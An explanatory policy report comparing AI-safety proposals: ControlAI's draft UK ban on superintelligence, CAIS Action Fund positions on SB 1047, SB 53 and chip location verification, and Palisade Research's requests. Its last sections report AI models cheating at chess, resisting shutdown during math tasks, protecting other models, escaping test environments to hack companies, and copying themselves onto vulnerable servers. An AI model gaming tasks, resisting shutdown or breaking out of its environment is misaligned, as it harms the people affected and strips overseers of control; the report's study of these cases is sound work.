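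The bill Sobel introduced has the same main parts as ControlAI's earlier draft, judging by Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It bans the development of superintelligent AI, restricts its precursors, punishes offenders with large fines or prison, and requires the government to seek a treaty. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", which is close to the bill's definition.

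### Resources, skills and accelerants

Most of ControlAI's draft bill concerns precursors, the things that bring superintelligence closer. The bill divides them into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats each differently.

**Resources** are measurable inputs to AI development. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would have to list computing power (compute) as one and could add others. Under section 12, the minister would designate suppliers of AI compute, starting with the largest. Each designated supplier would record who its customers are, how much compute they get and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

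Section 12 does not limit how much compute anyone may own or use. A developer could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, without breaking the rules on resources. The government would probably know about the training run from the supplier's records. If a minister thought the work might contribute to superintelligence and was likely to break the law, section 26 would allow an order to stop using the chips.

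**Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. Section 5 lists four:

- breaking into computer networks;
- manipulating people into serious harm;
- obtaining money to buy staff, services or infrastructure;
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots.

An AI system has one of these skills only if it can act independently. A person who approves its decisions as a formality, or carries out its orders, does not count as in control.

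Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, even by accident. The Home Secretary would write the detailed rules, which must cover removing harmful material from training data and ensuring that training does not reward dangerous behavior. The rules must also deal with harmless abilities that carry over to dangerous ones, as programming skill might to hacking. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats they address, why they should work and why they go no further than necessary.

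**Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only one the draft requires the minister to list is automated AI research, which includes using AI systems to choose research ideas, design and train models, or develop AI chips. Section 14 makes it an offense to intentionally pursue this goal, even if the attempt fails or the resulting system is far from being able to threaten the state.

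This is a more precise version of the 2024 rule against AI improving AI. The test in section 6 is whether the AI acts with "material autonomy", rather than whether it plays a major role. An AI acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A programmer who asks an AI to write a function, and decides where it goes, would therefore not break the rule.

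The new test has a loophole, however. Section 5 disregards human involvement that is only a formality, but section 6 has no such wording. A company could let AI systems run its research, have an employee approve a list of their plans every morning, and reasonably argue that a person had approved each stage. If courts accepted that argument, the ban would barely slow automated research.

None of these lists would exist when the law took effect, because a skill or accelerant counts only once the Home Secretary has specified it in regulations. Under the draft, the minister "must" specify the four skills and automated AI research, but has no deadline. A reluctant government could therefore leave the most practical parts of the law unused for some time.

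### The offenses and their penalties

Section 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally, or to help someone else do so. It also covers reckless development, where a person ignores a substantial risk that their work will lead to superintelligence. A developer accused of acting intentionally could not argue that the system was meant to cure diseases, or that the company was following its own safety policy. Section 9 bans deploying or operating a superintelligent system.

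Individuals would face up to life in prison. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the £18 million figure would matter only for companies with a turnover below £180 million. If the offense continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. It would also have to order the destruction of the models, data and hardware involved, unless they were needed as evidence.

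The same penalties apply to automated AI research. Breaking the rules on precautions would bring only a fine, with the amount left to later regulations. Section 20 of the draft mistakenly attaches this fine to subsection 13(7), which requires the minister to review a report, instead of subsection 13(9), which contains the offense.

Employees could be guilty as well as their company. To escape liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known what was going on, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would consider seniority in sentencing, so a director could expect a harsher sentence than a junior engineer. The draft also calls for legal protection for whistleblowers and for developers who report an accident.

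The bans bind the Crown, so the British government and its armed forces could not build superintelligence either. The bans mostly do not apply to companies abroad, but work counts as British if a substantial part of its technical, computational or organizational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A company that trained its models in Texas might therefore be covered if it planned and directed the work from London, but not if it did all the work in Texas.

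### How could a court tell?

If a company had trained a powerful model that had never left its servers or harmed anyone, a prosecutor trying to prove it superintelligent under section 3 would have to show that it could defeat British authorities. A court cannot test this by staging an attack on the army, and the law is meant to prevent a real one.

Prosecutors could point to tests of the model's abilities, but a jury would need much better evidence than a test score to convict someone of building a system that could overpower the state. Scholefield and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. They also discuss Luca Righetti's argument that the tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may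 still be of little use to an amateur.

ControlAI's draft largely avoids the problem by requiring prosecutors to prove what the developer was trying to do, which is easier. Section 7 treats deliberately improving a precursor skill as work designed to help develop superintelligence, so prosecutors would not have to show how close the model was to defeating anyone.

The rules on recklessness cover accidental improvements. Suppose a company trains a model to write better software, and the model also becomes much better at breaking into networks without human help. The prosecutor would first call an expert to testify that the improvement was material. Under section 8, the court would then presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. It would ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. If the company had ignored the government's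 precautions in a way connected to the risk, the court could find it reckless on that basis alone unless there was evidence to the contrary. The court would also consider whether the company had ignored warnings or test results.

A company could defend itself by citing extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not measures meant to control a superintelligent system once it existed. ControlAI evidently does not want developers to rely on such control measures working.

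This question is much more practical for a court, because experts can compare two versions of a model on the same hacking tests without having to imagine a war between the model and the state. But the answer depends heavily on the word "material". The draft counts an improvement as material if a qualified person would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the skill, and qualified people will often disagree. The Home Secretary could set numerical thresholds, but courts would treat them as evidence, not conclusive proof.

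The consequences of that judgment are severe. A company that skipped a required precaution would normally face a fine. If its model also improved materially at hacking, the same lapse could contribute to life sentences for its managers. Judges might be reluctant to rely on a presumption here, because the prosecutor would not have to prove that the danger was real.

The shortcut also applies only to development. Section 9 bans the use of "an ASI system" and contains no presumption based on precursor skills. If someone downloaded a dangerous model and ran it, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the model could defeat the authorities.

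### Inspections and emergency orders

For a finished model, the government would have to rely more on its administrative powers. Inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and test AI systems. They could bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction based on a reasonable belief that a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if the company had not broken any law. Each direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament.

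These orders resemble the "kill switch" in Miotti's 2023 paper, which would have let officials halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. He wanted governments to practice by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The bill does not require such drills of AI companies, though the government would have to rehearse its own emergency plans every six months. ControlAI's separate *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* uses a different definition of superintelligence, which includes the ability to upend international stability.

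### A duty to negotiate

A British ban alone would have limited effect, because American companies develop most of the leading models. Section 32 would therefore require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with restrictions on precursors and enough inspection to give reasonable confidence that countries are complying. Britain would have to host or co-host a meeting of ministers every six months. The first annual report to Parliament would have to set out the government's negotiating aims.

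A law can oblige a minister to negotiate but cannot make other countries agree. The draft names only Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as governments that Britain must consult. It lets the minister decide whether to consult China, although MIRI's treaty could not start without China. ControlAI also says little about how states would enforce the treaty on one another. It says the treaty should include ways to "induce" other countries to join, but the draft does not mention military force, which MIRI's treaty authorizes as a last resort.

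The domestic ban would come into force three months after the bill became law, even if the treaty was not in place and no other country had acted. If none followed, developers could move their work abroad, and Britain would have less influence over how they did it. ControlAI accepts this risk because it sees national laws as the way to build support for a treaty.

### What ControlAI left out of the bill

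| Earlier proposals, 2023–2025 | ControlAI's draft bill, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | No AI that could defeat the state's authorities |
| No AI improving AI | Automated AI research is a crime |
| No AI breaking out of its environment | No direct equivalent, but restrictions on hacking skills |
| No AI without a safety case | Precautions set by the government |
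| Licenses for training above 10²⁵ FLOP | No licenses or training limit |
| Licenses for data centers above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Customer records and reports from designated suppliers |
| An independent AI regulator | Powers for the Home Secretary, who may delegate them |
| A joint international laboratory | A duty to seek a treaty, with no laboratory |

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the outline of its campaign, still calls for a licensing system. It also calls for proof, before a company runs an AI, that the AI will not use forbidden capabilities. The bill includes neither measure.

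Leaving out licenses has a practical advantage. Better algorithms would let capable models stay below a fixed licensing threshold, as they would with MIRI's limits, but a ban based on skills would still apply to those models.

The bill's disadvantage is that developers do not need permission for a large training run, which an official would have examined in advance under the earlier plan. The developer instead decides whether the run is legal, and the government may have to find out about it from a supplier's records, an inspection or a whistleblower. Miotti also wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, but the bill largely returns it to the state, apart from the presumptions about recklessness.

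Because the bill omits the joint laboratory, it also provides no way to resume developing advanced AI. *A Narrow Path* described a 20-year delay during which scientists would learn to build powerful systems safely. The bill has no expiry date and no exemption for approved research. If Britain hosted GUARD, its scientists would be committing a crime if they tried to build a superintelligence, even one they believed they could control. Parliament would have to change the law before they could start.

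## What does the Center for AI Safety ask for?

Requests associated with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) come from three sources that don't fully agree. CAIS itself does research and makes public statements about risk, but it has no equivalent of MIRI's draft treaty or ControlAI's bill. The Action Fund, its lobbying arm, asks for specific laws, and its federal requests are mostly about AI chips. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, also speaks for himself, and in November 2026 he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs.

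CAIS's best-known statement, the 2023 sentence on extinction, did not name a policy. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, which CAIS publishes, the statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risks. In October 2025 the newsletter reported on an open letter from another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The newsletter praised the breadth of the letter's coalition but did not say that CAIS had joined it.

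### A California law for the largest models

The Action Fund's most ambitious attempt to regulate AI developers was SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The fund was a co-sponsor, which in California means an outside group that helps develop a bill and campaigns for it.

The final version of the bill covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but only if the computing cost more than $100 million. In 2024 the two thresholds were roughly equivalent. An H100 running at half its theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million hours of chip time, which costs about $112 million at $2 an hour. If the price of chip time halved, the same training run would cost $56 million and the bill would no longer cover it. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from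 2027 onward, but the cost threshold would have risen only with inflation.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down promptly. Critics worried that the shutdown requirement would prevent developers from openly releasing a model's weights, since they can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled.

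Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that an AI committed with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, as well as other harms of similar severity. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

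An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to California's Attorney General within 72 hours, and would have been barred from punishing employees who reported dangers to the authorities. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

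### When could California sue?

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but would not have made them liable for every harm their models caused. A court would have judged a developer's care partly by the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models. This is close to the duty of care that Bourgon proposed in 2023. But comparing companies would make a developer with poor precautions look reasonable if all its competitors were equally careless.

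Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's safety rules. The largest penalties applied if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was at most 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that spent $100 million on computing would have paid up to $10 million for a first violation. That is much less than the $500 million of damage in the definition of critical harm, but the state could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

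An earlier version of the bill would have let the state seek penalties for negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener narrowed this provision in August 2024 after AI companies, including Anthropic, objected. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order a developer to stop breaking the law. For someone worried about extinction, that power matters more than damages because the state could use it before the harm occurred.

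SB 1047 was still much less restrictive than MIRI's treaty. It set no upper limit on training, and a developer did not need official permission to start.

### The veto, and what survived

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system.

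The first objection is a fair criticism of training compute as a measure of danger. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
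| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general prohibition |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
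| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Not required |
| Penalty | Up to 10 percent of training compute costs, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

Fortune (2026) summarizes SB 53 as a law on transparency, safety disclosures, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In the first section's terms, SB 1047 combined an evaluation mandate with liability, while SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but it largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. If it breaks its own rules, the maximum fine per violation amounts to no more than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

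The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. Encode, an AI policy group that sponsored the law, says its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was a central figure behind SB 53 and had previously worked at the fund.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November 2026 California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. These resemble SB 1047's stricter rules on shutdowns and audits, although a monitor inside a laboratory could notice problems much sooner than an auditor who visits once a year.

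### Chips at home

In Washington, the Action Fund's requests concern hardware more than developers. The fund wants more federal money for the chip industry, faster permits for chip manufacturers, and immigration rules that help skilled workers stay in the United States. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former congressional chief of staff who "played a key role" in shaping the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*. The law subsidizes American chip factories.

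The CAIS Action Fund wants chip factories outside Taiwan mainly because China might invade the island. The fund expects that an invasion would do less damage to China's AI industry because China is paying for its own chip factories. This is a good argument for building factories elsewhere, but they would also add to the world's supply of AI chips in peacetime, and the fund's priorities don't limit how large a model an American company could train with those chips.

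The fund also wants a registry of the most advanced AI chips, like the one Bourgon proposed to the Senate. It wants better enforcement of export controls, including a public-private foundation to support the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces them.

### How would a chip prove where it is?

Export controls are of limited use if buyers can smuggle chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. If these were all H100s in a single data center, running at half their theoretical speed, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days. The chips were probably spread among many buyers, but the estimate suggests smuggling could support training on the scale SB 1047 was meant to regulate.

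The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported advanced chips. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement, and would require exporters to report chips found where they shouldn't be.

One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so

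maximum distance ≈ 200,000 km/s × reply time / 2.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometers away. It might be in a Malaysian data center across the border, but not in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without stealing the key.

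This method cannot show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent computing time on the Malaysian chips over the internet, and the chips would still pass every location check. Location verification helps against smuggling but does not replace checks on cloud customers.

The fund endorses the bill partly because location verification can work "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". But in its own priorities, the fund also calls for geofencing built into the hardware, which would make a chip unusable in an unauthorized country and is hard to distinguish from a kill switch. Geofencing would deter smuggling more strongly than a location report, but foreign customers might reasonably fear that the US government could later change the list of authorized countries.

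### Giving the government more information

The CAIS Action Fund set out its wider program in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. The fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* groups its requests under nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. These headings come from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Hendrycks had just published with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Krovi called the paper "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, so the center, its lobbyists and its founder had much the same program on this subject.

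For nonproliferation, the fund asked for mandatory location verification and a system of licenses and notifications for exported chips. These licenses would cover hardware sales, whereas ControlAI once proposed licenses for training models. For deterrence, the fund's requests included gathering more intelligence on foreign AI projects and building cyber weapons that could discourage rivals from pursuing dangerous projects. The fund also wanted stronger reporting requirements for American developers, so that the government would know about new capabilities and risks. For competitiveness, it asked for secure supplies of drones and robots, in addition to its requests on chips and immigration.

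Reporting requirements would give officials information, but officials would also need the expertise to check it. In its priorities, the fund calls for the AI Safety Institute, the government's center for testing advanced models, to take a leading role among similar institutes abroad. In its reply to the consultation, the fund suggested "potentially repositioning" the institute to focus on export control enforcement. The institute could do both with enough staff, but tracing smuggled chips and testing models for dangerous abilities require different experts. If the budget stayed the same, the change would probably leave fewer people to evaluate American models.

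In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept testing among its tasks. The AI Action Plan, published that July, told agencies to explore location verification for advanced chips, one of the fund's main requests, but did not make it mandatory.

The fund also wants companies that provide advanced AI models to check who their customers are and report on them. SB 1047 included a similar requirement for cloud companies, meant to find out who might be training a large model. Checks by the model's provider would help identify people who use a finished model to plan a cyberattack. They would not work for models with openly available weights, because users can run those without an account.

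### Making science ten times faster

The CAIS Action Fund has also joined the American Science Acceleration Project, an initiative led by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat. The project aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the fund says it supports "bold, responsible investments in AI, compute, and scientific infrastructure" to speed up discoveries in areas such as biosecurity and clean energy.

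This is in tension with CAIS's rules for its own research. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* explains that the center avoids research that makes AI safer only by improving a model's general capabilities. Its researchers would therefore not build a more capable general model just because it would also be somewhat safer, while its lobbyists support public spending on AI and computing power that could help others build one. The two positions are compatible if the money goes to specialized tools, such as models that predict protein shapes, but the fund's announcement doesn't limit its support to those.

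### Hendrycks calls for a pause

By late 2026 Hendrycks was asking for much more than the fund's published program. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). He would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, make those models more reliable and secure, and help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

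Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years. He now thought that "a more blunt intervention" was necessary and that the US midterm elections had made politicians more willing to discuss one. The moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before the panel.

Like MIRI's halt, the pause would leave existing models in use and exempt specialized ones. How much it would restrict depends on what counts as one of the biggest training runs. Many companies could continue building fairly large models under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the two California bills, but almost nobody working on general AI could do so under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

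Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance it would take depends on the size of the limit. To perform 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 6,400 H100s running at half their theoretical speed. A government could look for clusters of that size without inspecting small businesses or private computers. But the pause would be indefinite, and as with MIRI's treaty, the government would have to look for ever smaller clusters as algorithms improved. That would eventually take the kind of surveillance Hodak described.

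On the day of the panel, CAIS also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) says CAIS joined the coalition behind the statement, while *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says CAIS led it. The statement does not ask governments for anything. Its signatories include both Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster technological progress, so signing it did not commit CAIS to a pause.

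The Action Fund's priorities do not mention a ban on superintelligence, a pause, or federal pre-emption, which would let a national AI law override state laws such as SB 53. The fund does not appear to have announced a position on any of the three in the second half of 2026.

Pre-emption became a pressing question in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws. In November Trahan released an updated version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as setting a federal floor. A floor normally leaves states free to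 pass stricter rules. The choice between these approaches matters to the group that co-sponsored SB 1047, since pre-emption could prevent California from trying again.

### Should a safety group promote an American lead?

The CAIS Action Fund says it promotes policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against threats to national security. One objection is that a country trying to stay ahead has less time to make its systems safe, and its rivals will hurry in response. It also makes little difference which country builds a superintelligence first if nobody can control it. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States to stop along with everyone else.

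The fund answers that the United States has "a narrow window" to shape global norms and secure critical technology, and that economic security is part of national security. A country with a strong chip industry can refuse to supply dangerous projects, would have more influence in negotiations, and would be less exposed to a war over Taiwan. These are good reasons to prevent smuggling and build factories outside Taiwan, but weaker ones for speeding up American AI, because the extra influence reduces risk only if the government uses it to slow the most dangerous work.

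AI safety advocates have a similar dispute about companies. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one side as wanting to persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities, and the other as wanting the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. CAIS rejected Anthropic's version of the second approach when CAIS signed the statement in November, yet the Action Fund makes a similar case for keeping the United States in the lead.

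The comparison is not exact, because the fund does not propose that the United States race to build self-improving AI. But in its consultation reply, the fund proposes deterring foreign rivals from high-risk projects while mainly asking American developers to report more about theirs. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the fund wants only China to slow down. Hendrycks's pause would apply to American companies too, so the fund could answer that complaint much better if it adopted his proposal.

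## What does Palisade Research ask for, and do its experiments support it?

Palisade Research has published few specific demands. In its most detailed formal position, a 2024 comment, it asked the US government to collect more information from AI developers. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, goes much further when speaking for himself. He wants the United States and China to stop AI systems from taking over AI development. Palisade mostly offers officials evidence, especially from its chess and shutdown experiments.

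### Five requests to the Commerce Department

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies developing advanced AI models or large computing clusters report to it regularly. Palisade Research replied in October with five recommendations:

- Employees could report safety concerns or misleading company reports to the bureau, ideally anonymously and with protection from retaliation.
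- Bureau staff would interview employees every quarter, choosing them from a company roster.
- Companies would forecast when they or others would build models with certain dangerous abilities, such as evading human control through deception.
- Companies would summarize their most important defense-related information in a short form that non-experts could understand.
- Companies would report any major new capability that posed an imminent security risk within five days.

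These are all transparency measures. MIRI's draft treaty also has officials interview AI researchers, but mainly to catch banned work, whereas Palisade wanted officials to learn what employees knew and feared. The five-day rule would have given officials earlier warning than SB 53's incident reports, because companies would have had to report a dangerous new ability even if nothing had gone wrong yet. The bureau's proposal drew on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked three months after Palisade commented.

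In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Palisade Research said the government has "almost no ability to impose limits" on AI systems that could escape human control, including systems that improve themselves with little human input. It did not propose particular limits, but it planned to help policymakers draft proposals that would be ready when events required them.

Until then, Palisade sees its role as informing people. By the end of 2025 it had briefed dozens of policymakers, including members of Congress, on its own research and on other groups' findings that had not reached Washington. It also helped Nate Soares of MIRI prepare for interviews about his book, and in February 2026 it started a YouTube channel. Officials may find a research group easier to trust if it isn't promoting a bill, but Palisade's staff do have views on policy. Its head of policy, Dave Kasten, co-wrote ControlAI's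 *A Narrow Path* before he joined.

### What Ladish wants

Ladish gave his own position in May 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *All Compute Is Food*. He called it "pretty insane" to go ahead with full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. He thought people might be ready for it in five or ten years, once researchers understood what motivates AI agents and how to trust them.

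He wants governments to know where advanced chips are and roughly what people are doing with them. The United States and China could then check on each other and agree to hold back from the most dangerous work. He thinks the monitoring is technically feasible and politics is the bigger obstacle. Companies could still use AI to develop medicines and other products.

This resembles ControlAI's proposed ban on automated AI research more than MIRI's treaty, because Ladish did not suggest a general limit on the size of training runs. The host, Nathan Labenz, summarized him as believing that only an international agreement would work. Ladish said, a little less strongly, that most of his hope lay in such an agreement.

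He has also warned a much wider audience. According to TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026), he told viewers in September that AI companies could slow down but were still working toward systems that could build smarter AI.

### Cheating at chess

Palisade's chess study, published in February 2025, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the ones that succeed are strengthened. Palisade suspected this training would make models pursue a goal even by means people would not want.

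Palisade Research told several models to win against a chess engine. It reports that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, often cheated without being prompted to cheat. Two models of an older kind, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Palisade later repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and found that it cheated more often.

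The engine was Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, so a model had little chance of winning fairly. Palisade called the result "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of an instruction in a way its author did not intend. The difference between the two groups fits Palisade's suspicion about reinforcement learning, although the models also differed in other ways. The study is weaker evidence that models disobey people, because cheating was one way to do what the researchers had literally asked.

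### Would a model let someone switch it off?

The shutdown study is a better test of disobedience. Palisade announced its first results in a thread on X in May 2025 and in a blog post that July. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Ladish followed with a longer paper. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), describes the version published this year.

The researchers had thirteen models solve a series of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

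OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the study, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they said shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

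A 2 percent rate would matter in a widely used product. If each run were independent, the chance of at least one case of resistance in 100 runs would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

In February 2026 Palisade reported a similar demonstration with a robot dog controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that the robot mainly made the problem more vivid. He did not think anyone would lose control of a system at this level, because the user could cut off access to the model or the company could turn it off in the data center.

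### Confusion, survival or an unfinished task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same setup in 2025 in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The team reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning showed a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the researchers clarified that complying with shutdown came first.

According to Thorstad, the team also tried explaining the shutdown in the prompt, telling the model that it would be wiped and replaced with a more capable one. Resistance disappeared in this case too, which is strong evidence against a survival drive, because a model that was trying to survive should have resisted harder.

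Ladish agrees that the models were probably not afraid of dying. He told The Cognitive Revolution that DeepMind had compared two explanations, survival and confusion over conflicting instructions, and overlooked the one Palisade favored. Palisade thinks that training pushes models so strongly to finish tasks that they sometimes ignore other instructions. It tested DeepMind's exact prompts on more models, and some still resisted part of the time. Ladish concluded that ambiguity was "definitely part of it" but could not explain everything.

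The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think the models were mainly trying to finish the math problems. They differ over whether clearer instructions are enough to prevent the behavior, and Palisade's new tests suggest that they aren't always. But a model may still misunderstand a prompt that seems clear to a person, so the remaining cases don't prove that it understood the instruction and disregarded it.

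Policymakers can miss this distinction. Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade in a House hearing as evidence that AI had sometimes chosen its own goals over those of the people who wrote its code. In the shutdown study, though, the models pursued a goal that the researchers had given them. The experiment showed a model giving one human instruction too much weight over another, which is a real fault but a different one from inventing its own goal.

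### What newer models have done

The models in these experiments are now old. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to protect other models. They did this more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, the pursuit of a task would not explain every case of resistance.

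Later in the year, AI agents caused trouble outside such experiments. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents communicated with one another and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in May, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials had known of this for weeks without disclosing it.

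These incidents are better evidence than the chess study that agents will break through barriers, because the agents affected real companies. They are weaker evidence that agents will resist shutdown, since an agent that leaves its test environment may still stop when told to. OpenAI's failure to disclose the German case also supports Palisade's earlier request that employees have a way to report directly to the government.

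Palisade now studies self-replication. Labenz says it found in its latest tests that even openly available models can break into vulnerable servers and set up working copies of themselves there. This bears on Ladish's reassurance about the robot, because a developer cannot switch off a copy on a computer it does not control.

### Which laws would the results justify?

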